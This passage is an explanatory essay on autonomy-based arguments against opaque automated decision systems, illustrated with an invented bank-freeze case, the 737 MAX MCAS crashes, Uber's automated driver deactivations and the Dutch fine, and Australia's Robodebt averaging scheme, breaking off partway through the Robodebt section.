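# Autonomy and Individual Freedom as Arguments Against Large Opaque Automated Systems

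## What does the argument from freedom say, and what do its terms mean?

The argument from freedom is a moral objection to large automated systems, meaning software that banks, public agencies, courts and online platforms use to make decisions about people without a person deciding each case. Its defenders hold that such systems can take choices away from people, and that this counts against the systems even when they work as intended. Most of the ideas behind the objection are older than computers and come from moral and political philosophy, where writers have long asked what people owe one another as beings who run their own lives. In 2021, Rubel, Castro and Pham applied these ideas to software in a book, *Algorithms and Autonomy*, which argues that many worries about automated decisions are fundamentally worries about self-government.

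An invented case illustrates the argument. Marta, a home carer, finds a flat closer to her work. On Thursday evening she tells her bank to send the deposit, due by noon on Friday. At two in the morning a fraud-detection program flags her transfer and several thousand other unusual payments, then cancels the transfer and freezes her account. She finds out when her card fails at a petrol station. The man on the helpline can see only the word "restricted" and has no authority to lift the restriction. By Friday afternoon the landlord has let the flat to someone else. The account works again twelve days later, but nobody ever tells Marta why it stopped working.

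### The argument, premise by premise

1. People have a claim to direct their own lives, and anyone who overrides their choices acts against that claim.
2. Some automated systems override people's choices.
3. Large, opaque systems do this to many people at once, for reasons those people cannot discover and by means they cannot stop.
4. Earlier technologies did so less.
5. Therefore there is a moral reason against building such systems, and against submitting to them.

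To override a person's choice is to block, reverse or replace it without their agreement and without giving them a way to prevent this at the time. The bank overrode Marta's choice when its software cancelled her transfer. If the software had messaged her and waited for her to confirm the payment, it would have delayed the transfer without overriding her choice.

The claim that people may direct their own lives is a moral one, so data cannot settle it. The premises about what systems do are factual, and they could be true of one bank's software but false of another's. The argument depends less on the comparison with earlier technologies than it seems to. If a system overrides people for reasons they cannot discover, that is a reason against it whether or not clerks using paper files once did the same. The comparison helps explain why anyone should single out software. A defender who gave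 it up could keep the conclusion, but would also have to apply it to many paper bureaucracies.

The conclusion also applies to two groups of people. Designers and the organisations that employ them have a reason not to build such systems, which concerns what they do to other people. The reason not to submit to the systems applies to Marta herself, who might sensibly decide that the convenience is worth the risk, or might have no real choice, since it is hard to receive wages without a bank account.

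### A reason against something, and a verdict on it

The argument from freedom gives a reason against using large opaque automated systems, but deciding whether to use one requires weighing that reason with all the others, for and against. In *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021) describe the duty to respect people's self-government as a prima facie duty, by which they mean a weighty duty that gives way only to weightier considerations.

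Marta's bank may have such considerations. Thieves would have emptied other customers' accounts that night, and if the bank could protect those customers only by stopping every suspicious payment at once, it may have acted rightly. Marta still has a claim in that case, which is why the bank owes her a quick check, an explanation of what happened, and perhaps some money for the lost flat. Her claim is also why the bank should switch to a method that lets it ask customers before cancelling their payments, as soon as one exists.

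Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) make the same allowance in *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility*, their book's chapter on the concept of autonomy. They write that interfering with someone's decisions limits autonomy but "may well be justifiable". In *Some Cases, Some Ground Clearing* (2021), the book's opening part, they also decline to judge the technologies overall, because the systems change too fast and people can put them to useful ends as well as pernicious ones.

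The strength of the reason depends on the choice at stake. Laitinen and Sahlgren borrow a contrast from the philosopher Charles Taylor: hindering someone's religious practice is a grave matter, while making a driver stop at a red light restricts her movements but hardly affects her autonomy. By that measure, a spam filter that hides a newsletter is trivial. Showing that automated systems override choices therefore does little to support the argument, which mainly needs to show which choices they override and for how many people.

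### What autonomy is

A person is autonomous when they govern their own life by values and reasons they accept as their own. Engineers also use "autonomy" for a machine's ability to run without outside control. Laitinen and Sahlgren call this functional autonomy and accept that a robot vacuum cleaner has it. The argument from freedom does not involve this second sense.

Self-government is more than getting what one wants. Rubel and colleagues imagine an employee whose boss tells her to work unpaid hours or lose her job. She prefers to keep the job, but her choice is not autonomous because he has coerced her. Nor would it be autonomous if he lied to her that the firm would collapse without the extra hours. In a subtler case, an employer keeps promoting others past a capable worker, who gradually decides that management jobs are unattractive anyway. Nobody has threatened or deceived her, but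 she has adapted her preference to the options she was given.

Philosophers draw several distinctions within autonomy, and one that matters for automated systems is between *local* and *global* autonomy. Rubel and colleagues describe Ali, who runs most of her life as she likes but whose employer keeps assigning her projects she dislikes and ignores her requests for others. She has global autonomy over her life but lacks local autonomy at work. Bari has local autonomy but lacks global autonomy, because her family and community have fixed her duties, including obeying her husband, but leave her plenty of latitude in how she carries them out. Marta loses local autonomy when her account is frozen. The loss would be closer to global if the freeze lasted for months and she needed that account to receive her wages and pay for rent and medicine.

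A second division, which Rubel and colleagues take from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, separates autonomy as a *capacity* from autonomy as a *right*. The capacity is the ability to assess the world and decide accordingly, and the standard is low enough that adults generally meet it. The right is the claim that others recognise this ability and leave certain decisions to the person who has it. Feinberg also distinguished the successful exercise of the capacity, and an ideal of exercising it well among other people. A hostage keeps the capacity while her captors prevent her from using it, so she keeps the claim against them. The argument from freedom depends on this distinction, since Marta has a complaint because the bank stopped her from doing something she was still able to decide about. Laitinen and Sahlgren also base the claim on people's undeveloped potential, because otherwise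 those whom discrimination had prevented from ever becoming self-governing would have no complaint.

Accounts of autonomy also divide into *psychological* and *personal* ones. Psychological accounts concern a person's relation to her own motives. John Christman's version, which Rubel and colleagues use, requires competence (she can form intentions on her values and reflect on them) and authenticity (sustained reflection on those values would not alienate her from them). Marina Oshana thinks this leaves out too much. She describes a wife who wholeheartedly values being subservient, has no say in the household's money or its important decisions, and has none of the skills or connections that would let her leave. Oshana argues that this wife may pass every psychological test but does not govern her life, because she lacks the actual power to. Rubel and colleagues don't choose between the two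 accounts, because they think both sides usually recognise the same wrongs and differ over how to explain them. Both accounts are useful for thinking about automated systems. A feed that slowly reshapes what someone wants threatens her psychological autonomy, while the bank threatened Marta's personal autonomy by taking away her power to act on what she wanted, without changing what she wanted.

Oshana's account is one of several *relational* views of autonomy. Feminist critics had objected that older theories treated people as self-made and cut off from everyone else. Relational theorists hold that support and respect from others are part of a person's autonomy, not merely helpful to it. On this view, a person can depend on others and still govern her own life. For example, someone who lives on a state payment can be self-governing, provided that nobody can attach improper conditions to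 the payment or end it arbitrarily.

This changes the argument from freedom, because Marta wants the bank to keep serving her, not to leave her alone. People depend on supports such as a bank account or a disability payment to run their lives, so an organisation whose software withdraws one overnight has removed a condition of their autonomy. Supporters of automation can also appeal to the relational view, since software that reliably got payments to people would be supplying such a condition.

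### Two roots: Kant and Mill

For Immanuel Kant, a rational being is autonomous when it follows moral laws that it gives to itself. Someone who blindly obeys authority or acts on impulse is not acting autonomously. Because every person is capable of autonomy, each must always treat others as ends and never merely as means. Later writers mostly keep the idea of self-government but put fewer limits on it. A person may live by her own plans and attachments, as long as these leave room for other people's.

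John Stuart Mill's utilitarianism supports freedom of choice on the grounds of well-being. People are generally well placed to know what is good for them and how to get it. Choosing for oneself is also part of living well, in addition to any benefits the choice brings. Anyone with a reason to promote people's well-being therefore has a reason to respect their choices.

If the software really does know better than Marta what is good for her, Mill's case loses its claim that people are the best judges of their own good and must rely on the value of choosing for oneself. A Kantian can still object that whoever overrides Marta for her own good is managing her like an object, however good the forecast. Neither argument will persuade a reader who gives autonomy no weight. Rubel and colleagues concede this and start from the assumption that autonomy is valuable.

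### Negative freedom and domination

Negative freedom is the absence of interference by others with what a person could choose. Isaiah Berlin, the twentieth-century philosopher most closely linked with the idea, described it as the area within which other people leave someone to do or be what she is able to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) contrasts it with positive liberty, which is acting so as to take control of one's life and realise one's fundamental purposes. During the freeze, Marta has the money and wants to pay, but the bank prevents her, so she has lost negative freedom. If she were merely too poor to rent the flat, no one would be interfering, and on Berlin's account she would still have the negative freedom to rent it. Negative freedom also differs from autonomy. The employee who works unpaid because her boss lied to her is not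 governing herself, even though nobody blocks her.

A person is dominated when they are subject to a power that can interfere with their choices and that they cannot check, whether or not it interferes. By this definition, a worker whose boss can fire her on a whim is dominated even if the boss is kind, and Marta was dominated on Wednesday, before anything had happened.

### Automated system, opacity, scale

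An automated system is software that makes or carries out decisions without a person deciding each case, together with the organisation that runs it. This definition includes the organisation, following Rubel and colleagues, who treat such systems as both social and technological. In Marta's case, a program froze the account, but managers at the bank decided that helpline staff should not be able to unfreeze it. A definition that covered only the code would leave out the managers' decision.

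Opacity is the inability of those affected, and sometimes of the operators, to find out why a system produced a given result. Its causes include technical complexity, trade secrecy and deliberate obscurity. Rubel and colleagues recount the case of Carmen Arroyo, whose son Mikhail had an accident in July 2015 that left him unable to speak, walk or care for himself. She wanted him to move into her apartment after he was discharged. The manager of the complex ran his name through CrimSAFE, a tenant-screening product, which reported a disqualifying criminal record but gave no date, offence or outcome. Mikhail had never been convicted of a crime. The manager turned him down without knowing what he was supposed to have done, and his mother could not contest the record without those details.

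Scale is the number of people and areas of life that one system, or several copies of it, governs. If five banks license the same fraud detector, Marta may be unable to escape it by changing banks. Scale can also change the character of an intrusion. Rubel and colleagues give the example of New York police, who stopped people in the street more than 4.4 million times between 2004 and 2012. A single stop is brief and does most people little harm. But the stops were so frequent, and so loosely connected with crime (98.5 percent of the frisks for weapons found none), that residents, especially Black and Hispanic residents, lived with constant exposure to arbitrary power. The example supports the argument's concern with scale, but it counts against the claim that earlier technologies did less, because officers filling in forms produced this exposure without software.

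### Why this is not a complaint about error or bias

Narayanan (2025) observes in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that discrimination has become the main ground for criticising automated decisions. The argument from freedom is a separate complaint, as two variations on Marta's case show. Suppose the fraud detector is as accurate as any could be and errs equally often for every group of customers. The bank has still cancelled a payment that was hers to make, without telling her why or giving her a way to stop it. Or suppose the program cancelled the payment because it correctly predicted that she would regret taking the flat. Although the program made no error, overriding her decision is if anything more offensive in this case.

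A Wisconsin judge referred to risk scores from COMPAS, a proprietary tool for predicting reoffending, when sentencing Eric Loomis. The pre-sentence report had warned that the scores were not suitable for deciding how severe a sentence should be. Rubel and colleagues grant that Loomis may well have received the same sentence without the scores. The tool appears to disadvantage Black defendants, but Loomis is white, so he was not an obvious victim of that disparity. They argue that the court still wronged him. If they are right, neither material harm nor unequal treatment can explain why.

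Narayanan asks whether using COMPAS would be just if investigators had found no racial disparity. He thinks several objections would remain, including that defendants find the scores hard to understand or challenge, and that detaining people to prevent future crimes may fail to respect them as responsible agents. He makes a similar point about hiring software that grades applicants on recorded video answers or on how long they wait before popping a virtual balloon. He argues that making people's prospects depend on performing for a machine demeans them, even if there is no disparity between groups.

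Rubel and colleagues, who press this separation hardest, also accept a limit to it. They imagine a tool, EVEN COMPAS, that sorts defendants into a group that reoffends about 20 percent of the time and one that reoffends about 80 percent of the time, with the same rates for Black and white defendants. They also assume that penalties are sensible and the police do not discriminate. Such a tool, they say, "might not be problematic". Their test for any system is whether everyone subject to it could reasonably endorse the principles that allow it. They treat reliability and an even spread of burdens as necessary for passing that test, but not sufficient. Reducing error and bias therefore weakens the objection from freedom but need not remove it, since an accurate, even-handed system may still wrong people by withholding information from them. Narayanan's question about detaining people for crimes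 they have not yet committed would also apply to EVEN COMPAS, however well it predicted.

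## How can an automated system override what a person has chosen?

Marta's bank interfered with her in two ways on the same night. Its software cancelled a payment she had ordered, and it froze her account, which blocked any other payment for the next twelve days. Designers can also interfere earlier, by building a system in which nobody can attempt a certain act, or by using what they know about a person to influence what she decides. These examples show four mechanisms: countering an act in progress, withdrawing a permission or status, removing an option in advance, and steering the choice itself. They affect the person's position differently, and it is doubtful whether steering is an override at all.

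### Countering an act in progress

Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had flight software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed the aircraft meeting the oncoming air at too steep an angle, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The Associated Press reported in *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* that MCAS relied on a single sensor. On Lion Air flight 610 from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, the left sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the right, and MCAS acted on the faulty reading.

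KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, reconstructed the flight second by second in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019). MCAS pushed the nose down, the captain used the electric trim to bring it back up, and a few seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. After the crew retracted the wing flaps for the last time, this happened 21 times in just over five minutes. The first officer spent much of that time reading out a checklist for unreliable airspeed, which was only a symptom of the bad sensor. Then the captain handed him the controls. Most of the first officer's corrections lasted a second or two, too short to undo what the software had done, and near the end he was pulling on the control column with 93 pounds of force. The recording stops about a minute after the handover, and all 189 people on board died.

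The pilots had no training on MCAS, which was largely unknown before this accident, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. They also had little information in the cockpit about what was wrong. Boeing's certified design included a message telling pilots that the two sensors disagreed, but a software error limited the message to aircraft with an optional display, which Lion Air had not chosen. Boeing learned of the error after the aircraft entered service, judged that it did not affect safety, and put off fixing it until the next software update.

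A different crew had met the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight and landed safely. An off-duty pilot in the observer's seat warned them that the plane was diving, and the captain then used the cut-out switches to stop the stabiliser from moving electrically. When he turned the power back on, the nose dropped again, so he cut it off and the crew adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight. His written report mentioned neither the runaway stabiliser nor the switches, so the engineers in Jakarta had no record of how he had regained control.

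KNKT's investigators criticised the design and certification of MCAS, Lion Air's maintenance and pilots, and a Florida firm that had supplied a component, as Anchorage Daily News reported in *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019).

On 10 March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. Ethiopia's investigators blamed "uncommanded" MCAS inputs, again set off by faulty sensor data, according to The Jakarta Post's *NTSB rebukes Ethiopia over Boeing 737 MAX report* (2023). But the NTSB, the American accident investigator, pointed out that Boeing had sent information about MCAS to all operators of the aircraft four months earlier. Regulators had told airlines to pass on Boeing's instructions, though Aviation Week notes that they did not require formal training. The NTSB thought that a crew following the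 existing procedures could have recovered the plane. France's accident investigator, the BEA (2023), accepted the Ethiopian analysis of MCAS's part in the crash and disputed mainly the treatment of the crew's performance.

This disagreement bears on whether MCAS overrode the pilots, because a system overrides a person only if the person has no means of stopping it at the time. Both crews had cut-out switches within reach, but pilots can use a switch to stop the software only if they can work out, in the few minutes available, that the stabiliser is moving by itself and that the switch will stop it. The Lion Air pilots had a poor chance of working this out. The Ethiopian pilots had a better chance in theory, and the investigators were in effect disagreeing about how much better it was in practice.

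Each copy of MCAS acted on one aircraft, using a fixed rule rather than machine learning, and a Boeing engineer could have explained that rule to a pilot in a couple of sentences. So a system can override what a person is doing without operating at a large scale or relying on an inscrutable model. The pilots didn't know about the rule because Boeing had left it out of their training and manuals, and simpler software would not have fixed that.

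The crashes illustrate how a system can override a person better than they illustrate a wrong to freedom, because what the victims' families lost is far graver than a captain's control of his aircraft. A system can also counter what someone is doing and still serve her purposes. Anti-lock brakes release a brake that the driver is pressing hard, which helps her stop without skidding, as she wants. Boeing's designers presumably also meant MCAS to help pilots fly safely, but when it received a false reading, it opposed both what the pilots were doing and their reason for doing it.

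### Withdrawing a permission or status

Many acts require a status that an institution has to recognise. Marta needs an account to pay by card, and a driver needs one to accept rides, so Uber can end a driver's work by deactivating her account. An organisation can withdraw that status by changing an entry in a database. The change blocks everything that depends on the status at once, including acts the person has not yet considered, so the organisation need not oppose any particular act. A frozen account stays frozen until someone changes it back, whereas MCAS interfered for seconds at a time.

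*Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar, 2024) explains why exclusion from a platform can do so much harm. People now deal with one another through what Lazar calls "algorithmic intermediaries", such as search engines, marketplaces, social networks and messaging apps. Whoever runs one controls access to other people as well as to a service, so exclusion can shut someone out of a market she depends on or disrupt a relationship she values. It can also undermine choices she made earlier, as when a driver who borrowed money for a car still owes it after the company has closed her account.

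A company might reply that closing the driver's account did not override her choice, because she agreed to it when she accepted the terms. Her agreement gives this reply some support if the terms made clear when the company would close accounts, but much less if they allowed closure for any reason, since she then did not know what she was agreeing to. And if every company offering such work has similar terms, she could only have refused them by giving up the work.

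### Removing an option in advance

A law against assault threatens to punish people who commit it, but software can make an act impossible. In Lazar's main example, Meta's virtual world Horizons, the company could have relied on a rule against groping other people's avatars, but it gave each avatar a boundary that others cannot cross. Digital locks on copyrighted files work similarly, as do the filters and training that AI companies use to keep a chatbot from giving out bomb-making instructions. Lazar argues that the AI companies share this power with the model, because they give it broad and sometimes conflicting principles and leave it to interpret them for each request.

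Lazar uses the term *pre-emptive governance* for shaping what people can do rather than punishing what they have done. He grants that locks and barriers did this before computers existed. But a wall is expensive to move, and a determined person can climb it or dig under it, whereas a company can rewrite software cheaply and set different limits for each user.

Lazar imagines a complete form of this power in Pre-Emptopolis, a virtual city where people spend most of their lives. Its designers have made every forbidden act impossible. Residents cannot hit or rob one another, and language models block any message that breaks the designers' rules. The city needs no law or punishment, and its residents have no duty to obey, because people can have that duty only if they are able to disobey. Residents could still ask what gives the designers the right to decide what is possible. Theories of political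 authority that deal only with coercion and law cannot answer that question, though Lazar thinks it can be answered in principle. He does not expect anyone to build the city with existing technology, since old code is costly to replace and no software is perfectly secure.

A resident who never wants to do anything forbidden will not notice any obstacle, but she has still lost negative freedom, which concerns what she could choose. She also cannot break a rule she thinks unjust and accept the penalty, as protesters have often done with laws. An update that takes away a feature she was about to use overrides a choice she has made. If she never thought of the option, the update overrides no choice, though others have still narrowed what she can do. Narrowing people's options is not always objectionable, because any designed thing makes some acts easy and others impossible. Few people would want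 the ability to grope avatars restored. The objection has force when people have reason to want the missing option and had no say in its removal.

### Steering the choice

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the word "nudge" for an arrangement that makes people more likely to choose what is good for them while leaving the other options open. A canteen nudges its customers by putting fruit at eye level. In 2017 the legal scholar Karen Yeung coined "hypernudge" for a version that runs on personal data. The canteen's shelf is the same for everyone and changes only when a worker rearranges it, whereas a hypernudging system records how each person behaves, changes what they see next, and adjusts again after they respond.

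Lazar counts hypernudging as part of pre-emptive governance because it makes some options easier and others harder before anyone chooses. He thinks it differs from ordinary nudging more than Yeung suggests. Thaler and Sunstein wanted nudges to help people without manipulating them, but a hypernudge can simply manipulate people for the benefit of whoever runs the system.

In 2019, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined manipulation as hidden influence that works by exploiting weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. Someone who persuades people gives them reasons they can examine. Someone who coerces people leaves them no acceptable alternative, and they know it. A manipulator gets people to decide as he wishes without their understanding how he did it. Digital platforms are well suited to manipulation because they collect data that reveal a person's weaknesses and can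 exploit those weaknesses privately, one user at a time.

Suppose, to extend the invented case, that the bank's app detects that Marta accepts offers most readily late at night after a double shift, and shows her an expensive loan at those times. She takes it. The bank has not blocked or reversed anything she chose. Nor has it replaced her choice with its own, because she weighed the offer, however badly, and could have closed the app. If influencing a decision were enough to replace it, every successful advertisement would be an override, and the word would no longer distinguish advertising from what the bank did when it cancelled her deposit.

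It seems better to treat manipulation as a separate wrong. An override leaves a person's judgement intact but prevents her from acting on it, whereas manipulation interferes with the judgement itself and can be harder to resist. Marta knew by the time she reached the petrol station that something had stopped her card from working, but she might defend the loan for years as her own idea. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since a company that hides the button for cancelling a subscription behind enough screens has come close to removing the option.

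Defenders of the argument from freedom therefore need an extra premise, with its own evidence, to extend it to steering. When Marta's card fails, the failure itself proves that something has blocked her. A personalised offer shows only that the company tried to influence her, and she may have wanted the loan anyway. Lazar takes the power of platforms very seriously but denies that it amounts to "secret strings to puppeteer the world". He also points out that much online manipulation comes from other users, whom the platforms have given an audience and an incentive.

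### Why the change comes so suddenly

Governments usually have to announce a new law well before it takes effect, because they rely on people to know it and comply voluntarily. A platform's owner doesn't need this cooperation, so a new rule applies to everyone as soon as the company installs it. Lazar observes that a company can alter a system for billions of people at once, and that one executive may be able to order this, as Mark Zuckerberg did when he had Facebook's News Feed changed to reduce the spread of politically polarising posts.

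Cut-offs make such changes more drastic. In another invented example, a company has 1,000 drivers whose ratings are spread evenly from 4.50 to 5.00. Its software gives no work to anyone rated below 4.60, which excludes 200 drivers. If a manager raises the cut-off to 4.65 one night, 100 more drivers have no work the next morning, though none of them has driven any differently.

Each person's loss is also unrelated to how much she differs from the drivers who stay. If ratings are averages over the last 100 trips, a driver on 4.64 would have reached 4.65 if one passenger had given her one more star. Without that star, she loses all of her income from the company, while the driver on 4.65 loses nothing. If the company had instead paid a bonus that rose gradually with the rating, the missing star would have cost her very little.

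Cut-offs also exist without software, as in an exam that a student can fail by one mark. But supervisors would need days to tell those 100 drivers in person, and in that time a supervisor might protest or a driver might find other work. Automation removes that delay. The company could restore it by announcing the new cut-off a month ahead and giving drivers a chance to raise their ratings. Much of the suddenness therefore comes from the company's decision not to give notice.

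### The foresight condition

A driver with a 4.62 rating who took out a car loan the week before the rule changed had made a sensible decision under the old rule. The new rule ended her work and also broke the connection between her choices and the results she could expect from them. Donoghue (2025) argues in *Freedom under algorithms* that this connection is part of freedom. The argument concerns algorithmic management, in which software assigns work, sets pay and disciplines workers.

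Donoghue starts from a theory, developed by feminist philosophers, of the free person as a "choosing subject". Each person has her own outlook, made up of her values, desires and commitments, and she expresses it through her choices. She is free when other people do not obstruct those choices. Illness or bad weather may limit what she can do, but on this theory only social obstacles make her unfree.

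Donoghue then argues that the theory takes a foresight condition for granted: a choice counts as free only if the person can reasonably foresee what will follow from it. He derives this from the example of a woman who wants to improve her health and orders the healthiest dish on a restaurant's menu. The waiter brings something else, and the same happens on every visit, with no pattern she can detect. She must eat whatever arrives. Nobody prevents her from ordering, but ordering is useless to her because it has no intelligible connection with what she eats. Donoghue does not say how much foresight is reasonable, only that more of it makes a person freer in this sense and that algorithmic management puts it at risk.

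Part of the risk is technical, because often even a machine-learning system's developers cannot trace how it reached a result. The system forms its own rules from data, whereas a person who knows the rules of a simple tax program can work out the tax it will calculate. Donoghue cites an argument by Kartik Hosanagar, a writer on algorithms, that the systems best able to cope with new situations also tend to be the least predictable. In 2016, the Go-playing program AlphaGo baffled expert observers with a move against the champion Lee Sedol. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games, played moves that commentators called "alien", and beat the original 100 to 0.

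The argument depends more on what workers report than on surprising moves in a board game, which are weak evidence about wages. Uber drivers complain that constantly changing prices make their earnings hard to plan. Couriers Donoghue interviewed in Britain described losing jobs or accounts for no reason they could discover. He calls this "managerial randomness", meaning that decisions seem random to workers, whether or not the program uses chance. This affects how workers behave even when no penalty follows. Uber's policy lets drivers cancel a trip if they feel unsafe, but researchers have found drivers accepting passengers they think are dangerous because they fear deactivation. An explanation afterwards would help these drivers only a little, because they needed to know the consequences when they were deciding, and the company may have changed the system by the next trip.

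Workers lose a shared social understanding when their manager is no longer a person. People who share a culture know roughly what others will excuse. They can imagine themselves in a manager's place, and over months they pick up hints about what annoys her. On his first shift for Amazon Flex, one courier took about a dozen parcels back to the depot because it was too late to ring doorbells. An apparently automated email told him that Amazon expected him to attempt every delivery. He wrote back asking for some slack as a beginner and, as he recalled it, got much the same answer. Donoghue argues that the courier had relied on a norm that almost any human boss would recognise. The story doesn't establish that the norm failed because of software, since a person following a strict company policy might have sent the same second reply.

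Donoghue accepts that human managers can also be arbitrary, but answers that workers can usually learn how a bad manager behaves. They can put off asking for a day's leave, for example, when the manager is plainly in a foul mood. They have no comparable way to anticipate a program's decisions.

His answer is persuasive for people who work beside their manager every day, but much less so for those whose boss is new or works in a distant head office. It also assumes that the worker is good at reading people. A recent immigrant who does not yet know the local customs might find a published rating rule easier to predict than a supervisor who relies on hints. Software can be entirely predictable, as a fixed cut-off of 4.60 would be if the company told drivers about it and never changed it. MCAS also followed a fixed rule, but the Lion Air pilots could not foresee what it would do because nobody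 had taught them the rule. Foresight seems to depend on whether people can learn the rules and rely on them to last, which is especially hard with a machine-learning model that its operator keeps updating.

Foresight is also not enough for freedom. The residents of Pre-Emptopolis would know exactly what they could and could not do, yet they would not be free. A worker who has learned to time every request to her manager's moods is still subject to the manager's arbitrary power. Neither case refutes Donoghue, because he claims only that freedom requires foresight, not that foresight is sufficient. A harder question for him is how much of the drivers' insecurity comes from the software. He describes their situation as a combination of algorithmic management and self-employed status. The employed couriers he interviewed could turn to a union or an employment tribunal when they thought a manager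 had disciplined them unfairly. A company could give its drivers those protections and keep the same program.

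## What happened when automated systems cut people off from income or benefits?

The Uber drivers who told researchers they feared deactivation had some reason to. On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced that Uber had for years let software suspend drivers, and in some cases dismiss them, without a person reviewing the case first. Uber disputes part of this and has appealed. Much more is known about what went wrong in two older cases, in which governments used software to accuse benefit claimants of owing money, because courts and official inquiries have examined them.

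### Uber's drivers

Uber's software monitored how drivers drove and how passengers rated them. Uber automatically suspended drivers when the software flagged possible fraud or their ratings fell too low, and permanently closed their accounts if the ratings stayed low, according to the European Data Protection Board's official summary of the decision, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* gives examples of suspected fraud: taking an unnecessary detour to raise the fare, or accepting a trip without meaning to complete it. An honest driver can appear to do either, for instance by taking a detour around a closed road.

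The authority found that, from 2018 to 2022, Uber broke the European ban on fully automated decisions that seriously affect people and told drivers too little about the process. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said of the drivers that "from one moment to the next they no longer had any income" through Uber.

Nobody outside Uber seems to know how many drivers this happened to. The complaint came from 171 drivers in France, but the authority has not published a total (PPC Land, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, 2026).

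Uber gave drivers who lost their accounts too little information to understand or challenge the decisions, a spokesman for the Dutch privacy authority told Newman (2026) in *Uber fined €825m by Dutch privacy watchdog over driver-account deactivations*. Drivers also had trouble getting the data behind the decisions. The authority had already fined Uber 10 million euros in 2023, partly because, according to Digital Watch's *Dutch DPA fines Uber €10 million for privacy violations*, the company made it needlessly complicated for drivers to see their own records. In a separate case that year, an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay 584,000 euros to two drivers, one British and one Portuguese, because it had not been open about how software came to dismiss them. The penalty was growing by 4,000 euros for each further day Uber failed to comply, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's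 *Netherlands* (2023).

Accounts of how drivers could object differ slightly. *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority* (2026), a press release by the Swiss association PersonalData.IO, which supported the drivers, describes deactivation with no warning and no opportunity to appeal. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention" in the decisions. Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making*, a legal commentary, reports that the Dutch authority held that a human review counts only if the reviewer can change the outcome, and that Uber's did not meet this standard. An Uber employee may therefore have handled some of the cases, but this would not have helped a driver if the employee could not restore his account.

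The case came to light because drivers asked for their data. Brahim Ben Ali, a French driver who led the group, worked with PersonalData.IO to find out what data Uber held on them and how the company used it. The drivers then went to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, which complained to the CNIL in 2020 and added to the complaint in 2021. The CNIL passed the case to the Netherlands because Uber has its European headquarters there. The first drivers waited about six years for a ruling on whether Uber's treatment of them was lawful.

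Uber rejects the decision. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it did not permanently close those accounts without a human review, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It considers the fine disproportionate, partly because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. In a statement to Just Auto, the company said that the authority had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago", and that it now offers human reviews, safeguards and a chance to appeal. Uber says it ended the fraud suspensions in 2021 and the deactivations based on ratings in 2022, according to Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026).

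The authority and Uber contradict each other about permanent deactivations, and only Uber's internal records could show who was right. They disagree less about the fraud suspensions, because in its public replies Uber stresses how short the suspensions were and does not claim that a person decided on them. A short suspension is a smaller wrong than a dismissal, but it can still cost a driver a week's rent on the car, and he does not know while it lasts that it will be short.

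The figure of 126 drivers covers a single year and only those with low ratings, so it leaves out everyone Uber suspended on suspicion of fraud. Dividing the fine by 126 gives about 6.5 million euros per driver, which sounds disproportionate, but the authority did not calculate the fine per driver. It started from Uber's worldwide turnover, about 44.5 billion euros in 2025. The fine is about 1.85 percent of that turnover, and the law allows up to 4 percent.

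The authority accepts that Uber has stopped the violations. The fine does not compensate the drivers, but PersonalData.IO's founder, Paul-Olivier Dehaye, told Reuters that the group is preparing a class action to seek compensation. On 8 October 2026 the European Data Protection Board reported that Uber had appealed and that no court had given a final decision. *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), a note by the British law firm Mills & Reeve dated 4 November, mentions the appeal but no result. Uber is also still contesting the 2023 fine and a 290 million euro fine from 2024. Courts often reduce or cancel European fines of this size after years of appeals, so the amount may well change.

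### Robodebt in Australia

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid benefits. Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits to students and unemployed people, bases each payment on what the claimant earned that fortnight. The tax office gets its income figures from employers, who usually report a single total for a period of up to a year. Robodebt's software divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period and assumed the claimant had earned the average in each one. If the average was more than the claimant had reported at the time, the software calculated an overpayment and the government demanded the money back.

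This example uses an invented claimant, Dan, and simplified benefit rules. Dan does casual work at a cannery. From July to December he earns A$2,000 a fortnight and claims no benefit. From January the cannery has no shifts for him, so he claims a benefit of A$550 a fortnight and correctly reports no earnings. Under the rules, a claimant can earn A$100 a fortnight without losing any benefit, then loses 50 cents of benefit for every dollar above that.

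| | July to December (13 fortnights) | January to June (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
| What Dan earned each fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| What the software assumed he earned | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit he received each fortnight | none | A$550 |
| Benefit due on the assumed earnings | none claimed | A$100 |

The cannery correctly tells the tax office that it paid Dan A$26,000 that year. The software spreads this evenly over 26 fortnights, which comes to A$1,000 each. On that income, his benefit from January would have been reduced by A$450, half of A$900, to A$100 a fortnight. The software therefore calculates that Centrelink overpaid him by A$450 thirteen times, or A$5,850, although he owes nothing. The government often added a 10 percent recovery fee, which would bring his bill to A$6,435.

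Averaging works for someone with a steady wage. But people on these benefits have very often just stopped working or work irregularly, so the method was least reliable for the group the government applied it to.

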